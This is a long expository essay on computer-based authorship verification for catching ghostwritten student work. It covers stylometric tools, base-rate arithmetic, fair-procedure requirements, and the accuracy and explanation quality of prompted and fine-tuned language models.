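Enriquez, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Authorship Verification for Hired Plagiarism Detection*, present a tool that stores a student's essays, adapts to the student's style as new ones arrive, and shows instructors how a given text differs from the earlier ones. Their summary of the work gives no error rates, so it is evidence that someone can build such a tool, but not of how well it works.

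Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, used logistic regression on measurable features such as character sequences, function words and parts of speech. The AUC was 0.68 on essays by Swedish students of English, 0.79 on short answers by 46 students in Melbourne, and 0.83 on coursework by 20 software engineering students there. In the two Melbourne collections, the system detected only 63 and 69 per cent of texts swapped in from other students. It detected 61 and 79 per cent of answers written by GPT-4. The sample of 20 students is far too small to support firm conclusions.

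The system's list of influential features is more interesting than its accuracy. For the Swedish essays, the list included the letter sequence "nur". Oliveira and colleagues traced it to words such as "nursing" and "nurturing", and to an essay about a poem that features a nurse prominently. The verifier had probably learned something about a topic, and they could discover this because the feature was traceable.

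Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, report a much higher accuracy of 97.5 per cent on pairs of texts from a collection of almost 95,000 academic essays. But each same-author pair consisted of the first and last 500 words of a single essay, so both texts had the same subject and assignment and were probably written within a week of each other. A university needs to compare essays that differ in all these ways, and this result is weak evidence of how well the method would do that. Jang, Le and Wang (2026), in *Style-First Authorship Verification for Academic Integrity in the Generative AI Era*, designed their verifier for schools and collected a small set of school essays, but their tabulated results are for Reuters news stories, with a best AUC of 0.745. They plan to add language models later.

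In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) tested four language models on essays by learners of English. They gave each model five texts by a student and five by other people, told it to ignore topic, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the student had written a new text. In one test, the student had written half of the 20 new texts. Of the texts the models accepted as the student's, only 27 to 50 per cent were, depending on the model. Answering "yes" every time would have given 50 per cent.

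OpenAI's o3-mini did best, but it still rejected 30 per cent of the student's own essays, and each rejection could have led to a false accusation. These essays came from only three writers, and the models are now well out of date. The result also depends heavily on the set-up, since o3-mini reached an overall accuracy of 89 per cent in a separate test. I would not infer from this how a current model performs. The study is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that a capable chatbot can do the job before it has been tested on real students.

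### What the companies claim

Turnitin, best known for plagiarism software, sells a tool called Authorship Investigate. Turnitin's *Authorship released to higher education market* claims the tool gathers a student's past assignments, identifies outliers, and finds evidence in the language and in document metadata, such as the recorded author of a file. Chapman University's *New Tool to Help Uncover Contract Cheating* (2024) introduced it to staff as a way to detect and investigate contract cheating. A rival, Unicheck, said its tool Emma could predict whether a new paper was by the same student, according to Occupational Health and Safety's *Unicheck Debuts AI-Powered Contract Cheating Detection* (2019). *How stylometry works in StrikePlagiarism.com* (2026), a sponsored article, promoted analyzing writing style as support for "real academic decision-making".

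Independent evidence for these claims is scarce. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia tested an early version of Authorship Investigate with 24 markers, who judged sets of 20 assignments, six of them bought. The markers could then change their judgements after reading the tool's reports. Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019) reported that the markers identified 48 per cent of the bought work without the tool and 59 per cent with it. False alarms did not change significantly. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the assignments twice. The test was also not independent, because one of its authors, Mark Ricksen, worked for Turnitin. The company's *Machine learning effective in catching contract cheating* identifies him as its principal product manager.

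Ison tested three free programs on 500-word extracts from articles in an aviation journal. Their average accuracy ranged from 33 to 88.9 per cent. One program was at most 25 per cent accurate at distinguishing the known author's text from someone else's, but reached 87.5 per cent after Ison changed its settings. Ison could tell that the new settings were better because he knew the right answers. An investigator with a suspicious essay doesn't know who wrote it, and could keep changing the settings until the result matched the suspicion.

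A tool called Auth+ tests how well students know their submitted essays instead of analysing their writing style. It generates a short quiz from the essay in which students must recognise their own sentences, distinguish them from altered versions, and fill in missing words. A score below 75 per cent triggers a warning. Quesnel and Stoesz tried it with 24 computer science students and found that scores were related to working memory but not to other signs of contract cheating. The study had few students and no known cheats, so it can't show how many cheats the quiz would catch, but it suggests that an honest student with a poor memory could fail.

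### Screening every essay

Suppose a university runs 2,000 essays through a checking tool, and 2 per cent of them (40) are ghostwritten. The tool catches 90 per cent of those, or 36. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 1,960, or 98. The share of flagged essays that are ghostwritten is therefore:

36 / (36 + 98) ≈ 0.27

Nearly three in four of the flagged essays are honest work, even though the tool classifies 95 per cent of all the essays correctly. The tool flags 90 per cent of ghostwritten essays and 5 per cent of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 18, but the prior odds that an essay is ghostwritten are only 1 to 49. The university also misses four ghostwritten essays.

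The result depends heavily on how common cheating is and how often the tool flags honest work. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, including the Danish system at its normal threshold and at a stricter one that Stavngaard and colleagues chose to reduce false accusations.

| Tool and share of essays ghostwritten | Ghostwritten essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
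|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool, 2% | 36 of 40 | 98 of 1,960 | 27% |
| Invented tool, 10% | 180 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 67% |
| Danish system, 2% | 36 of 40 | about 288 of 1,960 | 11% |
| Danish system, stricter threshold, 2% | 33 of 40 | about 192 of 1,960 | 15% |

In the Danish test, about 86 per cent of flags were correct, because half the essays were swapped. At a school where 2 per cent of essays are ghostwritten, the same system would be wrong about eight of every nine students it flagged.

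Screening also exposes honest students to the risk of a false flag with every essay they submit. If that risk is 5 per cent per essay, a student who submits 20 essays has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false flag, assuming that the errors are independent. But errors probably cluster on students whose writing varies a lot, so some students will be flagged every term and others never.

Staff could instead run the tool only on essays that already look suspicious. If 30 per cent of those are ghostwritten, about 89 per cent of the hypothetical tool's flags will be correct. But this calculation assumes that the tutor's suspicion and the tool's flag are independent evidence. If the tutor grew suspicious because the essay didn't sound like the student, the tool may be detecting the same change of style, in which case its flag adds much less than the calculation implies.

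### Why students are hard to verify

New students have no earlier essays, and many others have only a few short ones. The general answers that Oliveira and colleagues collected averaged 106 words, far below the 500 below which standard methods start to perform poorly. One commercial tool requires at least ten pages of a student's original writing. The university also has to know that the student wrote the earlier texts. Patrick Juola, who uses computers to study authorship, proposed checking for a single author across a student's whole academic career, so that a bought essay stands out. This would miss a student who had bought every essay from the same person.

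Students' writing is also supposed to improve. A first-year student who learns to build an argument, cite sources and cut padding will write differently by the final year, and the tool cannot distinguish the effect of good teaching from a change of author. The Danish system's emphasis on recent essays helps with gradual change, but not with a sudden improvement after a writing course.

Differences between assignments also cause problems. Crockett (2023), in *Forensic Assignment Stylometry*, imagines an investigator with a report and two essays, where the student wrote the report and one essay and a ghostwriter wrote the other essay. Some methods group the two essays together, while others correctly group the student's essay with the report. An investigator who has only these three texts can't tell from the results which method to believe.

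People with the same first language share habits when they write in a second one. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, told a language model that an essay's writer had a particular first language, such as Turkish, and measured how predictable this made the essay. They repeated this for nine languages and chose the one that made the essay most predictable. This identified the correct language for 96 per cent of essays in one collection and 92 per cent in another. A verifier that relies on such habits could accept an essay that one Turkish speaker bought from another. It could also flag a student's own essay if a language tutor had corrected the errors that made it look like the student's earlier work.

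Students can pick up a teacher's style as well. In *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy*, Manzo (2026) compared the abstracts of papers by 2,501 pairs of researchers and their doctoral advisors, mostly mathematicians. Measured with one model, students' writing was 39.9 per cent closer to their advisors' than to a random author's in the same field. With two public models, the figures were 12.6 and 14.5 per cent. Shared research topics may explain part of this similarity, though it persisted when advisor and student published in different fields.

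Manzo then had the first model pick the author of a paper from a list of candidates. The model made 1,559 mistakes, and in 8 per cent of them it chose the real author's advisor or student, another student of the same advisor, or someone from the same doctoral institution. If the errors had been random, the figure would have been 0.7 per cent. A thesis chapter that resembles the supervisor's prose is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor wrote it.

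Many universities permit some AI assistance, which blurs the question further. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, define eight levels of student contribution, from wholly human writing to AI text disguised as human. Most of the detectors they tested struggled with the middle levels, especially AI revisions of a student's own draft, where many rules set the limit of acceptable help. Students' earlier essays are also becoming a less reliable baseline. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) finds that students' reports have moved towards the style of language models, with longer words and more abstract nouns. The verb "underscore" appears only in the newer reports. Some of these students presumably used a chatbot, while others may have picked up the style from reading a lot of chatbot prose.

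A mismatch with earlier work can thus come from a ghostwriter, a chatbot, a tutor, a new kind of assignment or two years of education, and the comparison can't show which.

### What a fair accusation requires

A finding of contract cheating can end a student's degree. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that public schools suspending a student for up to ten days must at least tell the student what the accusation is, explain the evidence if the student denies it, and hear the student's side. Longer exclusions may call for more formal procedures. In England and Wales, the ombudsman for student complaints, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, normally expects the university to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities.

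Adequate notice of an authorship check includes the tool's report, the score, the threshold, and the tool's error rate on comparable students. It also tells the student which earlier texts the university used, since one may have been a group project or a heavily edited application letter. To have a chance to answer, the student needs time to produce notes, drafts and the document's version history, and a decision-maker who will look at them. An appeal should go to somebody who took no part in the first decision and can question the tool itself, because checking only whether staff followed the steps won't correct a mistake in the score.

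Court rulings on AI-text detection concern a different question, but they show how much other evidence and procedure matter. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to undo its punishment of a student for using AI. Besides a detector's result, the school had citations to nonexistent books and a revision history showing far less work than classmates had done. In *Newby v. Adelphi University*, a New York court ordered the university to expunge a finding that had relied heavily on Turnitin's AI detector.

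Universities can also shift the burden of proof without meaning to. ABC News in Australia reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had wrongly accused students of using AI and had asked them for notes and search histories to clear their names. A student's drafts are good evidence of authorship, but a lack of drafts proves little, particularly if nobody told students to keep them. In *Your Text Looks Like from GPT*, Karnaukh studies academics who say that others mistook their writing for a chatbot's, and argues that it is unjust to discredit writers because of a computer's classification without substantive human judgement. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), which tested language models as detectors, likewise advises against treating their output as standalone evidence of misconduct.

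The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems used in education as high-risk, including those that evaluate learning outcomes and those that detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. Exam-monitoring software clearly qualifies. An essay checker is harder to classify because coursework written at home may not be a "test", though the tool might count as evaluating learning outcomes if its result decides the mark. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but never those that profile people, and storing a record of each student's writing habits could well count as profiling.

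If the checker is high-risk, the university must have competent staff oversee it and must tell students it is in use. A student can also demand a clear explanation of the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A model's rationale wouldn't meet that demand, because it describes the essay, not how the university used the output. The provisional postponement to 2 December 2027 also covers education.

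### A conversation or a finding

The best argument for these tools is that they could help a tutor decide which students to talk to. A tool that is wrong about 73 per cent of the students it flags is useless for deciding who cheated, but it narrows 2,000 essays to 134 and keeps 36 of the 40 ghostwritten ones. Talking to each flagged student for twenty minutes would take about 45 hours, which a large department could manage. The tutor can ask why the student chose a source, what an earlier draft looked like, or what a difficult paragraph means. Quesnel and Stoesz point out that such conversations can lead to extra support even when nobody has cheated.

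This works only if the conversation is low-stakes. An anxious student may explain their own essay badly, and a student who bought an essay may have studied it enough to explain it well. If the tutor treats a poor explanation as confirmation of cheating, the honest students among the 134 face a second unreliable test because they failed the first.

A fluent explanation makes this more likely. Suppose a student's combined score is 0.56, just below the threshold of 0.57. A tutor who sees only the number has to open the earlier essays and look for a reason. If a language model adds that "the measured, impersonal register departs from the student's usual conversational voice", the tutor can paste that sentence into a misconduct form, and the student has to rebut it.

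The model's explanation might be accurate even if the student is innocent. If the earlier texts were reflective journals and the new one is a lab report, the register really has changed, and the model may have based its verdict on that change, which would make the explanation faithful as well as true. If the explanation is not faithful, the student could rebut every point in it without addressing the actual basis for the verdict.

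Universities could reduce the risk by having tutors speak to the student before reading the model's rationale. They could also keep the rationale out of the case file until someone has checked each claim in it against the student's earlier work and classmates' answers to the same assignment. For example, a student's switch to an impersonal style in a lab report is not evidence of a ghostwriter if half the class made the same switch.

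## Prompting a general model to compare two texts

Asking a chatbot to compare two texts is called zero-shot prompting if the request contains no solved examples, and few-shot prompting if it contains some. Neither requires training a model or collecting hundreds of writing samples first. Stronger models have since replaced those used in the early tests, in 2023 and 2024, so the accuracy figures from those tests are mostly of historical interest. But some of the problems with the models' explanations had little to do with how strong the models were.

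### PromptAV

*Who Wrote it and Why?* (Hung, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt called PromptAV. The researchers had found that language models mostly answered "no" when asked for a plain yes or no. PromptAV instead has the model score how likely the texts are to share an author, from 0 to 1, and tells it to be moderately strict. The model is told to consider punctuation, capitals and special characters, abbreviations, writing style, idioms, tone, sentence structure, and anything else relevant. It then has to make a plan, carry it out step by step and give its score.

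A test with GPT-3.5 compared PromptAV with two general-purpose prompts on 1,000 pairs of IMDb film reviews. In 503 of the pairs, both reviews were by the same author. Chain-of-thought prompting just adds "Let's think step by step", while PS+ prompting asks for a plan but, unlike PromptAV, lists no features. With no solved examples, PromptAV was right 58.7 per cent of the time, PS+ 53.6 per cent and chain-of-thought 52.4 per cent. Two solved examples raised PromptAV's accuracy to 66.7 per cent, but with four it fell to 63.5 per cent.

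Always answering "same author" would have scored 50.3 per cent, so the zero-shot results are poor. They are also inflated, because Hung and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test pairs themselves, which nobody can do in a real case. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached 70.2 per cent after training on 74,400 examples from the same collection.

The solved examples included rationales written by GPT-4. The researchers gave GPT-4 the target score, 0.9 for a same-author pair or 0.1 for a different-author pair, and asked it to show steps leading there. GPT-3.5 was therefore imitating reasons that another model had written to fit a known answer. This may well improve accuracy, but it is a questionable way to obtain honest explanations.

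In one published example, GPT-3.5's rationale contradicted the recorded verdict. The model compared a review of a western with a review of a Hercules film. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, it gave a score of 0.3 and concluded that a single author was unlikely, partly because the films were different, which is an explicit case of topic leakage. But the threshold that gave this prompt its best accuracy was 0.1, so a score of 0.3 counted as "same author".

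PromptAV gave the same pair 0.7. Its rationale lists more "continuous capitalization" in the first review, with the film's title as the example. A title with capitalised words isn't continuous capitals, and the second review also contains such a title. Both reviews open with a line of dialogue from the film and then discuss how well the title fits. That is probably the most useful evidence in the two excerpts, and it appears in none of the three rationales.

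Hung and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct explanations to compare with the model's, and that some of the model's explanations cited vocabulary the texts didn't contain. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025) describes the same fault in AI-text detection, where a model called a passage about gravitational waves repetitive when it wasn't.

### Linguistically Informed Prompting

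Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, got much better results with stronger models. They compared four prompts. The first only asked whether the texts shared an author, the second added an instruction to analyse style and disregard topic, and the third asked the model to focus on grammar. The fourth, Linguistically Informed Prompting (LIP), combined the style instruction with ten features from Grant's work on forensic linguistics: phrasal verbs, modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, affixes, quantities, humour, sarcasm, typographical errors and misspellings.

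The model had to write its analysis before answering true or false. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so an analysis can influence the verdict only if it comes first. This order doesn't guarantee that the analysis did influence the verdict.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on blog posts and Enron emails.

| Model | Blogs, question only | Blogs, style prompt | Blogs, LIP | Emails, question only | Emails, style prompt | Emails, LIP |
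|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 63 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53 | 73 | 74 | 73 | 60 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 61 | 71 | 66 | 78 | 79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73 | 81 | 84 | 76 | 83 | 92 |

LIP came first or tied for first with every model on both collections. But each collection supplied only 30 pairs, and in half of them both texts had the same author. Huang and colleagues ran each test three times, apparently on the same pairs, since every accuracy figure for Mistral is an exact multiple of 1/30. With so few pairs, GPT-4's 92 per cent on emails is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 77 to 98 per cent. On the blogs, GPT-4 did better with LIP than with the shorter style prompt by the equivalent of one pair.

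GPT-4 made no false matches on the emails, but there were only 15 different-author pairs, too few to show that it would rarely make false matches in court. A system that wrongly matched one such pair in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no false matches among 15 pairs.

LIP may have helped partly by making the model more likely to answer "same author" for any pair of texts. On the blogs, GPT-4 identified 49 per cent of the true matches with only the question and 78 per cent with LIP, but its false matches also rose, from about 2 to 9 per cent of different-author pairs. Lowering the threshold for answering "same author" would also raise both rates, even if the model's analysis of the texts had not improved.

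The comparison with older methods is not very informative. BERT's similarity scores clustered around 0.9, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.5, so BERT classified every pair as "same author" and scored 50 per cent. A simple comparison of weighted word counts scored 73 per cent on the emails, close to the 76 per cent GPT-4 scored without guidance.

Huang and colleagues support their claim that LIP makes verdicts explainable with an annotated example and word clouds of the terms GPT-4 used in its analyses. "Humor" and "sarcasm" become prominent with LIP, but both words are in the prompt, so this mainly shows that the model discussed what it was asked to discuss.

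They also varied the list of features in a related test, in which the model had to pick a blog post's author from ten candidates. They say they removed one feature at a time, yet they call affixes and quantities "crucial" to GPT-4, which scored highest in those two conditions. That makes sense only if each prompt named a single feature. If they did remove one feature at a time, misspellings mattered most, because GPT-4 scored lowest when the prompt omitted them. Either way, the experiment shows how accuracy depends on the prompt. Testing whether misspellings affected a verdict would require correcting them in the text and asking again.

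### Latin sermons

*Sui Generis* (Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov, 2024) tested whether expert guidance would help with harder material. It used Latin sermons from the third to the seventh century, which are difficult to tell apart because the preachers shared a genre, a Bible and many themes. The researchers drew 660 pairs of passages from 22 authors, half of them same-author pairs. Each passage had about 500 words, roughly half what traditional methods often need.

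The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large with three prompts. One gave only the task, and another told the model to analyse writing style. The third added an expert's list covering word endings, syntax, figures of speech, vocabulary, tone, and how the preacher introduces biblical quotations. Each prompt also had a version that told the model to disregard topic.

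GPT-4o did best, with 80 per cent accuracy under the style prompt. Claude's best was 72 per cent. Both beat a language model built for Latin, which scored 69 per cent without further training on the task. Gemini and Mistral never scored above 57 per cent. The top two scores are respectable for short passages in Latin, which makes up little of the models' training data.

Adding the expert's list to the task lowered GPT-4o's score from 78 to 75 per cent and Claude's from 72 to 67. Only Gemini's rose, by one point. Schmidt and colleagues found that the models were good at spotting the features on the list but tended to read too much into them. For example, GPT-4o attributed two passages by Leander of Seville to different people, citing the rhetorical questions and exclamations in the first and the narrative and quotations from Solomon in the second. The description was fair, but Leander wrote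 in both styles. The model made the same mistake with Caesarius of Arles, who used long balanced sentences in one sermon and short conversational questions in another.

Telling the models to ignore topic had a large but mixed effect. With the style prompt, GPT-4o's false matches fell from about 8 to 2 or 3 in every 100 different-author pairs, but the share of same-author pairs it rejected rose from 32 to 57 per cent. A prosecutor might accept that trade-off, but a university that treated each rejection as evidence of cheating would accuse more than half of its honest students.

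Schmidt and colleagues also measured how similar each pair was in meaning. The answers of GPT-4o and Claude correlated with this similarity even when the prompt told them to ignore topic, and the researchers conclude that the models relied largely on meaning. This is plausible, but the correlation can't establish it. Preachers return to favourite themes, so passages by the same person tend to be close in meaning, and the answers of a verifier that looked only at style would show some of the same correlation.

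Asking a second chatbot is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Under the style prompt, Claude and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 81 per cent of pairs. Given their error rates, they would have agreed on only about 69 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. Mikros recommends checking whether several methods converge, and two chatbots with the same prompt hardly count as two methods.

### Reasoning models

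Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of them, o3-mini, scored 89 per cent in the test by Nguyen and colleagues mentioned earlier. With the same prompts, modelled on LIP, DeepSeek-V3 scored 74 per cent, GPT-4o-mini 45 per cent and Gemini 2.0 only 39 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning helps with verification. They may be right, but the test can't prove it, because the four models come from three companies and differ in too many other ways.

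*GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 480 pairs of German texts from Reddit and Twitter. The model did better with a short yes-or-no question than with LIP, whether the LIP prompt was in English or German. This reverses the earlier result for GPT-4, so a prompt that improves one model's results may not improve another's. GPT-5 may gain nothing from LIP's list of linguistic features because it already reasons before answering, or a list made for English may suit German badly.

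After fine-tuning on German pairs, Google's Gemma 3, a much smaller model with 12 billion parameters, beat GPT-5 by 3.1 percentage points in accuracy and 0.081 in F1. The wider gap in F1 suggests that GPT-5 answered "same author" less often, the reluctance that Hung and colleagues noticed in 2023. Without fine-tuning, Gemma did badly on the shortest texts and caught up with the trained systems only as the texts grew longer.

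The fine-tuned Gemma gives no reasons, which Kiefer and colleagues list as a limitation. Methods that use a model's word probabilities don't give reasons either, but *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) found them consistently better than prompting models of similar size. A court or university that requires written reasons may therefore be giving up some accuracy, unless it uses a system such as CAVE, whose developers trained it to write both a verdict and the reasons for it.

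GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models are stronger, so these scores probably understate what prompting can achieve today. Greater ability also makes the rationales harder to interpret. If a model can name an author from a single text, as *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports, it could recognise the writer of both texts but attribute its answer to similarities in punctuation.

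### Checking a rationale sentence by sentence

The annotated example from Huang and colleagues is worth checking because GPT-4 got it right. Both texts are blog posts by someone whose dogs kept escaping. The first goes on to wedding plans and a pet budgie, and the second is about a neighbour who threatened to shoot the dogs. Under the LIP prompt, GPT-4 answered "same author" and gave its reasons in four sentences. The table lists each claim in those sentences and what a reader would need to check it.

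| Claim in the rationale | What a check requires | What the posts contain |
|---|---|---|
| The writing styles are similar | Nothing could settle it, since it restates the verdict | – |
| Both are informal, with a similar tone | Quotations, and agreement on what "informal" means | "going good" in one, "Where to start?" in the other |
| Both use similar punctuation, including ellipses | A count | 6 ellipses in about 130 words, and 9 in about 140 |
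| Both contain typing and spelling errors | Quotations | "getign" and "ment"; "neighboure" and "instinc" |
| The errors suggest one author | A comparison with other writers | The posts can't answer this |
| Both begin sentences with "well" | A count, then a comparison with other writers | Once in the first; once in the second, plus twice after an ellipsis |

The rationale's claims about ellipses, errors and "well" are true of the posts, but it leaves out more specific evidence. Both posts use "there" for "their" and contain the phrase "to my surprise". An examiner would want to know about these similarities before the casual tone.

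The check also can't show why GPT-4 answered as it did. Both posts describe dogs getting out and the owner locking them up, so a system that compared only subject matter would have given the same verdict. The prompt told GPT-4 to disregard topic, and its rationale never mentions the dogs, but the Latin results are a good reason not to take this as proof that it ignored topic.

### How common is the feature?

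A shared feature is strong evidence only if few other people have it. Suppose, to invent some figures, that an analyst collects posts by 1,000 other bloggers. Of these, 600 often use ellipses and 50 write "there" for "their". Suppose also that the author of the known post always does both. The likelihood ratios for the two matches are then:

ellipses: 1 / 0.60 ≈ 1.7

"there" for "their": 1 / 0.05 = 20

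The spelling error is fairly good evidence, but the ellipses are almost worthless as evidence, even though they are the easiest feature to notice. GPT-4's rationale lists the two together without showing that misspellings might be ten times stronger evidence than ellipses.

Multiplying the two ratios, which gives about 33, is correct only if the habits are independent among other bloggers. They probably aren't, since people who type carelessly tend to do both. If 48 of the 50 bloggers who confuse "there" and "their" also use ellipses, the ratio for the two habits together is 1 / 0.048, or about 21, so the ellipses add almost nothing. A rationale that lists ten casual habits may in effect contain one observation, that both writers are casual.

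The ratio also depends on how often the author makes the spelling error. If it appears in only half of their posts, the ratio drops from 20 to 10. Estimating that frequency requires several known texts, so a prompt with only one isn't enough. GPT-4o went wrong about Leander for a similar reason. It treated a difference between two passages as a difference between two people without knowing how much Leander's writing varied.

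A large language model has processed far more writing than any linguist has read, so it may be able to recognise unusual habits. But its rationale doesn't identify a reference population or give a verifiable frequency. If asked how many bloggers confuse "there" and "their", the model would produce a percentage, but the defence couldn't tell whether it was an estimate or made up. LambdaG avoids this problem because its figures come from a known reference collection.

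Selection is also a problem, as with the twelve expressions in Kaczynski's writings. A model that has read both texts can list what they share and leave out the differences, and even two casual blog posts by different people will have something in common.

It would be more defensible to have the model suggest features before anyone opens the questioned post. An analyst could then count those features in that post, in the suspect's known posts and in posts by several hundred other bloggers. Only traceable features would qualify, which would exclude "casual tone".

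## Models trained to give a verdict with reasons

A detective who pastes a suspect's emails into a hosted chatbot sends confidential evidence to a company that may store it. Some researchers have therefore trained smaller models that can verify authorship on an investigator's own computers. *CAVE* (Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives confidentiality as a main reason for building such a model, along with the cost and changing outputs of hosted models. The texts in its tests averaged about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so including four solved examples of two texts each would add about 8,000 tokens to every prompt.

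Hosted models can change or disappear, which is one reason *Can AI interview?* (2026) gives for using local ones in research interviews. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for o3-mini, the best model in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, and 11 December 2026 for GPT-5, which Kiefer and colleagues tested on German texts. Fine-tuning a hosted model doesn't solve the problem, because OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions along with the models they are based on.

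Prompted models also gave scores that contradicted their reasons. PromptAV has a model rate the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that one person wrote both texts. Ramnath and colleagues show an example in which the model argues that the authors are different, then gives a score of 0.8 and explains it as high confidence in different authors. A program that reads only the score records "same author". On some blog pairs by the same author, this mistake counted as a correct verdict for PromptAV.

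InstructAV and CAVE are two attempts to fix these problems through rationale distillation, in which a large teacher model writes explanations for many pairs of texts and a smaller student model trains on them. The teacher may still be a hosted model, but it processes only the training texts, so the texts in a real case can stay in-house.

### InstructAV

*InstructAV* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the explanations for training, and told it whether each pair of texts shared an author. For a same-author pair, the prompt stated that one author had written both texts and asked the model to explain why, using eleven features such as idioms, tone and punctuation. The pairs came from film reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

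GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted the prompt and replied that the correct answer was no, so Hu and colleagues searched each explanation for phrases such as "written by the same author" and discarded any whose verdict didn't match the true answer. The filter checks only the verdict, so it can't detect a false claim about punctuation. They started with 20,000 pairs from each collection and used 10,000 of those that passed for training and 1,000 for testing.

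The student models had about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing all of them is expensive, so the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is a list of numbers entering one part of the model, W₀ is the original table of parameters that transforms it, and h is the result. The correction BA is the product of two much thinner tables. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Hu and colleagues chose a rank of 8, so B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers. Over the whole model, the corrections came to 4.1 million parameters, or 0.06 per cent of the total.

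The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The InstructAV rows are for Llama 2 7B, the best of three students.

| System | Film reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.7 | 70.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with LIP | 73.2 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with PromptAV | 75.5 | 72.9 | 59.7 |
| InstructAV, verdict only | 91.4 | 74.0 | 68.9 |
| InstructAV, verdict and explanation | 93.7 | 74.5 | 69.3 |

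The 93.7 per cent accuracy on film reviews probably overstates how well the system would do with a new suspect. The reviews came from only about 60 people, and Hu and colleagues don't mention keeping the test authors out of the training data. With 10,000 training pairs, each reviewer would appear more than 300 times on average, so the student model could have learned the habits and favourite films of particular people. Accuracy was much lower on tweets by 100 people and lowest on Yelp reviews by 1,000, though the tweets also averaged only 16 words.

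Training on explanations seems to have helped, but the two versions were tested on different pairs. The verdict-only version was tested on a random sample, while the version with explanations was tested on pairs that had passed the filter. If GPT-3.5 contradicted the prompt more often on difficult pairs, the filter would have removed more of those and made the second test easier. This could explain Llama 2's small gains, but is less likely to explain why the weaker student, OPT, improved from 52.4 to 71.4 per cent accuracy on tweets.

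Even a real gain wouldn't show that the student model reaches its verdict by reasoning. In the published examples, InstructAV outputs "The correct answer is yes" before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict.

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) examines why a teacher model's explanations help a student model learn. The researchers trained small models on commonsense questions, with the teacher's reasons placed before or after the answer. On one set of questions, GPT-2 scored 63.1 per cent after training on answers alone, 67.2 with the reasons first and 70.9 with the reasons last. It still scored 69.6 per cent when the researchers shuffled the words of the reasons that came last. The student was evidently learning which words go with which answers, and didn't need a coherent argument to do so. *Rationales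 Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that training with rationales sometimes makes a model less accurate.

### How good are InstructAV's explanations?

Hu and colleagues measured how similar the explanations were to GPT-3.5's and had people rate them from 1 to 5. Scores for PromptAV with GPT-4 are in brackets.

| Measure | Film reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
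| Word overlap with GPT-3.5's explanation (ROUGE-1) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.69 (0.51) | 0.72 (0.43) |
| Similarity in meaning to it (BERTScore) | 0.91 (0.86) | 0.90 (0.86) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Relevance to the texts | 4.24 (3.92) | 4.48 (3.67) | 4.30 (3.75) |
| Reasonableness | 3.98 (3.87) | 4.25 (3.22) | 4.32 (3.41) |
| Persuasiveness | 4.03 (3.56) | 4.28 (3.27) | 4.36 (3.50) |

The two similarity measures mostly reflect imitation, because InstructAV was trained on GPT-3.5's explanations and copies their layout, whereas PromptAV covers fewer features in a different format. The human ratings are more informative, and they should worry a judge because raters found the explanations most persuasive on Yelp reviews, where InstructAV was wrong about 30% of the time, and least persuasive on film reviews, where it was wrong about 6% of the time.

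Within each collection, verdicts with better-rated explanations were more often correct. Hu and colleagues compared the top-rated and bottom-rated quarters of the 100 rated examples from each collection. InstructAV was right on 23 of 25 film pairs in the top quarter and 22 of 25 in the bottom quarter. The figures were 20 and 17 for tweets, and 21 and 18 for Yelp reviews. The total difference is seven pairs, so the ratings are a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

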